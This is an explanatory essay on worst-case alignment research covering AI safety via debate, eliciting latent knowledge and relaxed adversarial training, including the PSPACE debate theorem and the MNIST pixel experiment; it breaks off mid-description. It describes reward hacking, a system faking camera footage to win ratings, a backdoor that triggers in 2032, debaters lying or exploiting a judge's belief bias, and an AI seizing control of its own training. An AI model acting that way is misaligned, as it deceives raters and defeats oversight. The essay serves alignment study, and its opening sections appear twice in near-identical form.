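# From worst-case alignment theory to experiments: debate, eliciting latent knowledge and relaxed adversarial training

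## What a worst-case alignment idea is

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of this work is experimental, with researchers training a system, looking at how it behaves and adjusting the training. In a smaller body of work, researchers ask whether a training method would still produce a safe system if everything they don't know about that system turned out badly, and they try to answer this by argument before anyone builds anything. AI safety via debate, eliciting latent knowledge and relaxed adversarial training all began this way, and researchers have since turned each into experiments they can run on people or models.

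### Training by reward

The systems in question are neural networks, or models, which are very large formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. A network takes an input, such as a sentence, as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds through a series of layers, and produces its output at the last one. The numbers it computes in between are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but there are a great many of them and they have no labels.

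Training sets the model's weights, and the standard procedure is gradient descent, which measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples (the loss) and nudges each weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A language model first learns to predict text this way. The next stage is training by reward, in which the model produces an answer and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is scored by a person or by a second network that has learned to imitate people's scores.

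A score reflects only what the scorer can see. If a model writes a program with a bug in it and the rater misses the bug, training reinforces programs that look right. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task any better, and it gets harder to catch as models improve. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a model that does AI research tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days. A rater who has only an afternoon can't redo that work, and may not be able to tell whether the model's justification for it is sound.

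The problem gets worse when the model has information the rater lacks. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), has illustrated this with a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. Some plans fake the footage. The system has to take the fakery into account to predict the footage correctly, but the people see only a pleasant video.

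### Averages, guarantees and stakes

Machine-learning researchers usually report averages. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that most of the field might consider a 99.9% success rate excellent, whereas for alignment the remaining 0.1% is the concern. At ten million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate means ten thousand failures. An average is an adequate measure if those failures are all clumsy sentences, but not if one of them is an act of sabotage.

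A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a method works for every case its stated assumptions allow, not only on average or in the cases someone tested. If L(x) is the harm a model does on input x, an average-case claim has the form "the mean of L(x), over inputs drawn from a distribution D, is at most ε", and a worst-case claim has the form "L(x) is at most ε for every x in the set X". The mean can be small even when L is very large on a few inputs, as long as D rarely produces them, and it can rise when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would not reveal the problem.

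The strength of a worst-case claim depends on X, the set of cases it covers. For example, a guarantee for every input of up to a thousand words doesn't apply to longer inputs. In alignment theory, X is often a set of something other than inputs, such as all the ways a network's internals might turn out after training.

Whether anyone needs the stronger claim depends on the setting. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. In his formal version, the goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where ρ is the most utility a single decision can lose, k is the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain on the results, and T is the total number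 of decisions. This gap grows more slowly than T, so the loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant in the O, the loss per decision is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million.

Now suppose a single decision could let the system seize control of its own training. Then ρ is about as large as everything at stake, and the bound says nothing useful. This is the high-stakes setting, where good average performance isn't enough. (Even in the low-stakes setting the bound is a theorem only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano argues informally that something like it should still hold.)

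Christiano points out that even when stakes are low, things could deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, none of which people understand. So he divides alignment roughly into finding a good objective to train on, which the low-stakes case isolates, and handling catastrophes. Developers can also try to make the stakes low. Buhl and colleagues imagine keeping their research model in an offline datacentre that its operators reset after each run of, say, twelve hours.

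### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a method for checking a claim about every possible case. The method is a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the strategy fails. One researcher can play both parts. In an invented example, a firm wants a model to translate contracts, and its reviewer reads the target language but not the source.

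1. The builder proposes a strategy: reward translations that the reviewer finds clear and consistent.
2. The breaker describes a test case. Some source clauses are ambiguous. One sets a deadline of thirty days, and in that language the phrase can also mean thirty working days.
3. The builder says what model they hope to get in that world: one that translates the clause and flags the ambiguity.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce, one that silently picks the smoother reading. The reviewer can't tell, and scores it at least as high.
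5. The builder may contest the story. Wouldn't the deadline clash with some other clause? The breaker fills in the detail: nothing else in the contract mentions it.

The builder hasn't shown that the first story is incoherent, so the builder needs a new strategy, perhaps having a bilingual reviewer check one contract in twenty. If the builder had shown that the story was incoherent, the breaker would have had to find another. The breaker answers the new strategy by describing a world with marine insurance contracts that no available bilingual reviewer understands, and a model that flags ambiguities except in those contracts. The breaker never runs an experiment or estimates how likely a story is.

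This method depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and in *My research methodology* Christiano (2021) says openly how far he will stretch the term. He tested imitative generalization, a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand, against a failure story in which an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. That story proved implausible because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are merely lower-level than ours or alien to us, remained plausible, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues also limit the breaker to clear-cut failures, where the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands while its own predictions depend on the right one.

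The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or with a hard case where every strategy anyone can think of fails. Christiano put the chance of finding an unbroken strategy at 25–50%. Even then, he didn't expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. A guarantee from this game is therefore weaker than a theorem, because its claim about all cases rests on capable people having failed to find an exception.

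### The dispute over the method

The main reason Christiano and colleagues give for working this way, rather than testing methods on existing models, is timing. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work well up to human level and fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to invent another. Weaker models might give no clear warning. Some failures can't be undone, because developers can't retrain a system that has already escaped their control. Working on paper is also faster, as a theorist can try out many strategies in the time it takes to implement one.

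The post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds a comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe this is usually true, because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure in milder conditions. The post then separates two situations that researchers tend to conflate. If a misaligned AI is searching for holes in its supervision, closing most of them achieves little, because it will use one that remains. Gradient descent isn't searching for holes. If half of the models it might find were aligned, the developer would have even odds of getting an aligned one, so the existence of bad models wouldn't show that training would produce one. This seems to me the weak point of builder and breaker, because step 4 shows only that training could produce a bad model, not how often it would.

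## What a worst-case alignment idea is

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their builders and users intend. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train a system, look at how it behaves and adjust the training. In a smaller body of work, researchers first ask whether a training method would still produce a safe system if everything they don't know about that system turned out badly, and they try to settle the question by argument before anyone builds anything. AI safety via debate, eliciting latent knowledge and relaxed adversarial training all began this way, and researchers have since turned each into experiments they can run on people or models.

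### Training by reward

The systems in question are neural networks, also called models. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers computed in between are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but there are very many of them and they are unlabeled.

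Training sets the model's weights, and the standard procedure is gradient descent. It measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples (the loss) and nudges each weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A language model first learns to predict text this way. In the next stage, training by reward, the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a person or from a second network that has learned to imitate people's scores.

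A score reflects only what the rater can see. If a model writes a program with a bug in it and the rater misses the bug, training reinforces programs that merely look right. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task any better, and it gets harder to catch as models improve. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a model that does AI research tasks worth five to fifteen days of a person's work. A rater with one afternoon can't redo that work, and may not be able to tell whether the model's justification for it is sound.

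The problem gets worse when the model has information the rater lacks. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gives a simple example. A system predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. Some plans involve faking the footage. The system has to account for the fakery to predict the footage correctly, but the raters see only a pleasant video.

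### Averages, guarantees and stakes

Machine-learning researchers usually report averages. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that most of the field might consider a 99.9% success rate excellent, whereas for alignment the remaining 0.1% is the part to worry about. At ten million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate means ten thousand failures. Clumsy sentences would matter little, but the average is the wrong measure if even one failure is an act of sabotage.

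A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a method works in every case its stated assumptions allow, not only on average or in the cases someone tested. Write L(x) for the harm a model does on input x. An average-case claim is that the mean of L(x), over inputs from a distribution D, is at most ε. A worst-case claim is that L(x) is at most ε for every x in the set X. The average can be small even when L is very large on a few inputs, as long as D rarely produces them, and it can rise when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would show nothing wrong.

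A worst-case claim covers only the cases in X. A guarantee for every input of up to a thousand words doesn't apply to longer ones. In alignment theory, X often consists of something other than inputs, such as all the ways a network's internals might turn out after training.

Whether anybody needs the stronger claim depends on the setting. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. His formal goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where ρ is the most utility any single decision can lose, k is the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. That gap grows more slowly than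 T, so the loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant that the O hides, the loss per decision is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million.

Now suppose a single decision could let the system seize control of its own training. Then ρ is about as large as everything at stake, and the bound says nothing useful. This is the high-stakes setting, where good average performance isn't enough. (Even in the low-stakes setting the bound is a theorem only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano argues informally that something like it should still hold.)

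Christiano points out that even when stakes are low, things could deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand. So he splits alignment roughly into finding an objective worth training on, which the low-stakes case isolates, and handling catastrophes. Developers can also try to make the stakes low. For example, Buhl and colleagues imagine keeping their research model in an offline datacentre that its operators reset after each run of, say, twelve hours.

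### The builder and the breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) check claims about every possible case by playing a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. One researcher can play both parts. In an invented example, a firm wants a model to translate contracts, and its reviewer reads the target language but not the source.

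1. The builder proposes a strategy: reward translations that the reviewer finds clear and consistent.
2. The breaker describes a test case. Some source clauses are ambiguous. One sets a deadline of thirty days, and in that language the phrase can also mean thirty working days.
3. The builder says what model they hope to get in that world: one that translates the clause and flags the ambiguity.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce, one that silently picks the smoother reading. The reviewer can't tell, and scores it at least as high.
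5. The builder may contest the story. Wouldn't the deadline clash with some other clause? The breaker fills in the detail: nothing else in the contract mentions it.

If the builder could show that this story was incoherent, the breaker would have to find another. The story is coherent, so the builder needs a new strategy, perhaps having a bilingual reviewer check one contract in twenty. The breaker then describes a world with marine insurance contracts that no available bilingual reviewer understands, and a model that flags ambiguities in every contract except those. The breaker never runs an experiment or estimates how probable the story is.

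Much depends on what counts as plausible, and in *My research methodology* Christiano (2021) is open about how broadly he interprets the term. One of his targets was imitative generalization, a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand. His failure story involved an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. He found this story implausible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that has to include the computer itself. But a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are merely lower-level than human ones or alien to them, was still plausible, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues' report also limits the breaker to clear-cut failures, where the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands while its own predictions depend on the right one.

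The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or with a hard case that no strategy anyone can think of can handle. Christiano put the chance of finding an unbroken strategy at 25–50%. Even then, he didn't expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a hole. The resulting guarantee makes a claim about all cases, but it is weaker than a theorem because its support is that capable people looked for an exception and didn't find one.

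### The dispute over the method

Christiano and colleagues give timing as their main reason for studying the worst case instead of testing methods on existing models. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work well up to human level and fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to invent another. Weaker models might show no clear warning signs, and some failures can't be undone, since developers can't retrain a system that has already escaped their control. A theorist can also try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

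*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds a comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, not because this is usually true, but because a scheme that survives the assumption also works in milder conditions. The post then separates two situations that researchers tend to confuse. If a misaligned AI is searching for holes in its supervision, closing most of them achieves little, because the AI will use one of the others. Gradient descent doesn't search for holes. If half of the models it might find were aligned, the developer would have even odds of getting an aligned one, even though bad models exist. This is a problem for builder and breaker, because step 4 shows only that training could produce a bad model, not how often it would.

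A commenter on the post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complains that the builder/breaker game makes researchers condition on one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose a model that has already learned about the world by imitation is then trained with plain reward. It might come to value the object it gets reward for reaching, or it might come to value the reward process itself, which would be bad. The outcome depends on details of how networks learn, and experiments could narrow it down, but the breaker rejects the method simply because the bad outcome is possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes much of this, saying its approach may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

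The post's author replies that step 5 exists for such arguments, that players can return to options they set aside, and that they can play for probable rather than certain conclusions. This answers the complaint about the rules but helps less in practice, because a builder whose best answer is "let's run it and see" has no move in a game played on paper.

Another critic, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, argues in the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that most such assumptions make the problem impossible. No learning method predicts well in every conceivable world. The critic also expects many assumptions with experimental support to hold all the way up to human-level AI. Another commenter replied that it depends on the goal. Accurate prediction in the worst case is hopeless, but it is sensible to ask for low regret, meaning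 a result not much worse than the best available alternative would give. The commenter suggested that "doesn't deliberately kill anyone" might be a sensible goal in the same way, but left open whether anyone can achieve it.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) disputes the critics' premise that worst cases are rare. It argues that training for coherence drives models away from simple internal representations, which a monitor could learn to read, and towards ones that no monitor can learn. Training would then tend to produce the worst case. This would be very important if true, but it is a claim about what training does in practice, so it needs the kind of evidence that worst-case reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary. The experiments the paper cites are consistent with the trend but don't establish it.

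Christiano has since changed his emphasis. The 2021 report describes solving its problem in the worst case as ARC's "plan A". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI, and presents ARC's theoretical work as a backup for that case. He now thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, and says he underrated it in 2016. One of the 2021 arguments, that models were too weak to show the failures that mattered, also holds less well now. He now sees no new conceptual step between a model that tries to hack into an outside website for reward and one that would try to take over a government. These changes don't affect the worry about irreversible failures.

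### From paper to experiment

When researchers test a proposal of this kind experimentally, it helps to keep track of four things: what the proposal assumes, the procedure it prescribes, the guarantee it offers, and what the experiment substitutes for each of these three.

The debate scheme of Buhl and colleagues shows how the answers fit together. It assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, that models don't hold back during training, and that nobody can win with a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. The procedure is to train a model through debates and to keep training it while it is in use. The promise is that the model errs in at most a small fraction of cases, in a setting that can tolerate that many errors. Experimenters in 2026 have no superhuman debater, so they might use an ordinary language model that can read a passage hidden from the judge,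 and the judge might be a smaller model. Their result applies directly only to these substitutes, and how much of the promise it supports depends on how well they represent a superhuman debater and a human judge.

The oldest of the three proposals is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018. Two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. The method has to work against every strategy a dishonest debater might try. The paper included a theorem linking ideal debate to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021. It aims to train a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its cameras don't show, such as the theft of a diamond from a vault. This has to work however training has shaped the model's internals.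 Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano and Evan Hubinger developed in posts in 2019, belongs to the high-stakes half of the problem. An adversary looks for any input on which the model would do something catastrophic. When it can't construct one, it may describe a set of such inputs, called a pseudo-input.

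## The debate game and its complexity-theory proof

Debate is meant to help a rater who can't check an answer alone. It adds a second system that is rewarded for exposing flaws in the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) define a game that models learn to play through reinforcement learning, and prove a theorem about how much debate could achieve if both players were perfect.

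### The rules

Call the two debaters Alice and Bob. The simplest version of the game goes like this:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

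The judge needs an instruction for step 4, and Irving and colleagues suggest giving the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns sides. Alice and Bob may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood. (The paper's one machine experiment, in which debaters reveal pixels of an image, does assign one of them to lie.)

Both debaters can use the same weights, which keeps them equally strong. The debates are needed only for training, so once it ends, developers can stop after step 2 and take the model's answer. As in other reward-based training, a network that imitates the judge can decide most of the debates. This network can be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

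The scheme rests on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If it fails for some subject, the same training rewards lies that convince the judge. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds as a separate empirical question for each setting.

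### One path through the tree

In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge may feel ready to decide. Then Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them resigns, having nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

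The full case for any destination is a tree containing every alternative, objection and reply. With ten possible statements at each turn and twenty turns, there are 10²⁰ complete debates. The judge reads only one, which is twenty statements long. This can be enough because each debater picks the branch that best supports its side. If Bob had a better objection to Alaska than proposing Bali, he would have used it, so when his best objection fails, the judge can infer that the others would have failed too. How reliable this inference is depends on how well the debaters play.

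Debate also requires some rules that people may find unnatural. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original claim. Bob has to refute only one of her points, whereas human competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. Without this rule, the debate would have to cover every branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who sees one of Bob's points refuted may still believe another that was more emotionally convincing. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence also fit the format awkwardly, and the debaters may have to state how confident they are in each piece.

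Go works in a similar way. The best move depends on the whole tree of continuations, and a novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, is a good one. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show its best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score. AlphaZero's training was in effect a debate with the rules of Go as the judge, and it produced superhuman play. But any human judge is less reliable than the rules of Go, which always determine the winner correctly.

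### From P to PSPACE

To find out which questions such a game could answer, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that reads a debate and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". They then use complexity theory, which classifies yes/no questions by how quickly the time or memory a computer needs to answer them grows with the length of the input.

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to carry out.

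NP is the class of questions where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of asking whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs. Without a list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

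So a judge who can work only in polynomial time can settle more questions with an adviser than alone. Adding an opponent and more turns extends the range further:

| Who speaks | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the judge decides alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice once | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number k of turns | k alternating ∃ and ∀ | ΣₖP |
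| A number of turns polynomial in the length of q | ∃ and ∀ alternating throughout | PSPACE |

Here q is the question, x and y are statements, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". The vacation question belongs in the third row. Alaska is the best choice if the judge prefers it to every alternative y that Bob could name. Alice can't prove this by listing the alternatives, because there may be too many, but Bob can disprove it by naming one better alternative. The classes with a fixed number of turns make up the polynomial hierarchy.

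PSPACE limits memory but not time. A computer can reuse its memory, so a small memory can support a very long computation. For instance, a program can count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ by checking the numbers one at a time, using memory only for the current number, the count so far and some working space. This takes little memory but more than 10³⁰ steps.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved this, or even that PSPACE is larger than P. If NP and PSPACE were equal, every "yes" that Alice could defend against Bob would also have a short proof, so in this model the judge would gain nothing from hearing an opponent.

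Confidence in the neighbouring conjecture, that P and NP differ, is high. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts it at 96%. Debate relies on a slightly different conjecture, that NP and PSPACE differ, which could be false even if P and NP differ. Aaronson had lowered his figure from 97% to 95% after the failure of the related exponential time hypothesis, on which researchers had built many other results. It stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula, takes exponential time. Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm.

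### The theorem

Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because it relies mostly on a textbook result.

1. Take any problem in PSPACE. By the textbook result, there is a polynomial-time H such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1, with polynomially many x's.
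2. Let Alice argue for "yes" and choose each x that follows a "there exists". Let Bob argue for "no" and choose each x that follows a "for all". H is the judge.
3. Suppose the answer is "yes". Then Alice has an opening statement that leaves her able to win whatever Bob replies, and she has another such statement at each later turn.
4. Suppose the answer is "no". Negating the formula turns every "there exists" into "for all" and the reverse, so now Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says.
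5. Under optimal play, then, the side with the right answer wins.

The proof of the textbook result closely resembles a debate. Suppose a program with a small memory runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice claims that it ends by printing "yes". She writes down what she claims the memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim about the output is false, her account of at least one half of the run must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong half. Alice then does the same for the midpoint of that half. After a hundred rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each round has the form "there exists a midpoint such that, for both halves, …", which is one ∃ followed by one ∀.

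The idea predates AI debate, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace it to work on "alternating" Turing machines that Chandra and colleagues published in 1981. The reverse inclusion also holds, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate by trying one line of play at a time and erasing it before the next. The problems that debate can solve are therefore exactly those in PSPACE, a result the paper abbreviates to DEBATE = PSPACE.

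The judge doesn't even need polynomial time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge has to read only about log n bits of the debate. If the judge's decision rule is a circuit of a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough, because Alice writes out the circuit's whole calculation, Bob points to one gate, and the judge checks only that gate.

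The halving argument can fail when the simulation is random. If every step includes some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final state would almost never occur. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question makes the theorem hold again. Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game, especially in chaotic environments, and leave a better protocol as an open problem.

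### Counting primes

The paper's worked example of a debate is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she must split her count between two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong.

| Round | Alice's disputed claim | True count | Her split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
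| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 15–16 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Before this, the judge only had to confirm that each split added up, for example that 4 + 3 = 7. Had Alice given the true counts for the first two halves, 4 and 2, the judge would have seen at once that they didn't add up to seven. She could have hidden the extra prime in 1–8 instead, but Bob would then have chosen that half. If she had claimed six and split it truthfully each time, both counts would have been correct at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about one number.

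Doubling the range adds one round. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate lasts a hundred rounds, and the judge does a hundred additions and tests one number of at most 31 digits. The best method the paper cites for finding the count directly takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about 10¹⁵. The debaters have to do all of that work, because Bob can't identify the half with the wrong count unless he knows the right one.

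Counting problems like this one belong to a class called #P. The paper places #P strictly inside PSPACE, which is also believed but unproved. Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody knows whether #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and write that they "do not expect tractable machine learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE". They draw a more modest conclusion from the theorem, that a system trained this way could in principle be limited only by the strength of the models and the quality of their training, not by what its judge can check unaided.

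As a worst-case guarantee, the theorem covers every question in PSPACE and every dishonest strategy. To carry it over to a trained model, one has to assume four things:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power.
- They play optimally.
- The judge never errs on the final step.
- Training reaches the equilibrium.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to a judge when skilled players choose which question the judge has to answer. In the prime-counting example, suppose the judge is right about every number up to 16 except 15, which it takes for a prime. Alice now wins with a false total of seven, because Bob can only lead her to 15, where the judge sides with her. If she truthfully claims six, she loses, because Bob steers to 15 and disputes her statement that it isn't prime. Optimal play produces the wrong answer every time, even though the judge is right about fifteen of the sixteen numbers.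 A single mistake of this kind would be enough even in a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, and pay less attention to whether the reasoning is valid, which the paper calls belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, especially if his reply depends on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Optimal debaters would probably learn to manipulate this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. The paper's possible remedies include majority votes among several judges, training for judges, and identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but say it is an open question whether people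 are above it.

A polynomial-time algorithm is also only a rough model of a person. A commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) points out that people can solve small NP-complete logic puzzles (among the hardest problems in NP) but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience.

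The judge's conclusion depends on optimal play. When a truthful Alice wins the prime debate, the judge has verified some additions and one number. The judge believes the total of six only because Bob would have found a wrong half if there had been one. If the judge can't assume that, it can accept only what the transcript itself proves, and as Hubinger observes, debate can then solve only problems in NP. Real models will play imperfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters would still be honest but miss some arguments, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

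Unlimited computing power is the least realistic assumption. Another commenter on Hubinger's post argues that physical machines can't solve problems outside P but perfect debaters would have to, so a safety argument about perfect debaters doesn't apply to any machine we could build. The reply was that it is still useful to know what training aims at, just as engineers put more trust in a learning algorithm that provably finds the best policy given infinite data. That is a fair defence of the theorem as a guide to research, but making it means conceding that the guarantee doesn't transfer to real machines. Limited debaters can also make arguments whose flaw neither side can find, a problem that later protocols try to handle with extra assumptions.

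Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, agree that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. They expect its advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned about the world. Their main criticism is that most earlier theory works out who wins when the debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas real debaters have to learn this from one verdict at a time. Training may therefore never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. In some cases they construct, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

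Lechner and colleagues' results are also discouraging about fallible judges. When a learner is trained on labelled examples, its error rate can settle near the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never do so. They construct problems on which a learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, and on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k verdicts wrong.

The 2018 paper already describes how training could go wrong even with a good judge. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once neither of them lies, they get no more practice at spotting lies and forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Having the current model debate older versions of itself sometimes prevents such cycles. Irving and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the success of self-play in Go, but knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge.

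## Debates about images

The theorem describes perfect debaters, so experiments need to test how well debate works with imperfect ones. In 2018, language models couldn't yet hold a sensible conversation, which ruled out machine debates in words. Debate is also meant for AI systems more capable than their judge, and most systems at the time were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues avoided both problems by using images. The debaters see an image and the judge sees almost none of it, so the debaters' extra information substitutes for greater ability.

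This set-up, called an information gap, uses extra knowledge as a stand-in for superior ability, and it is still common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate experiments often study judges who lack decisive evidence, such as a passage of text that only the debaters can read. An information gap is convenient because the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how often the judge finds it. But the debaters must be able to reveal something they can't fake, since a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin.

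### Six pixels of a digit

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie.

1. Both debaters see the image, and each names a digit.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel to the judge, up to a total of four or six. The pixel has to be part of the pen stroke, and they can't misreport it.
3. The judge scores how well the revealed pixels fit each of the two digits, and the higher score wins.

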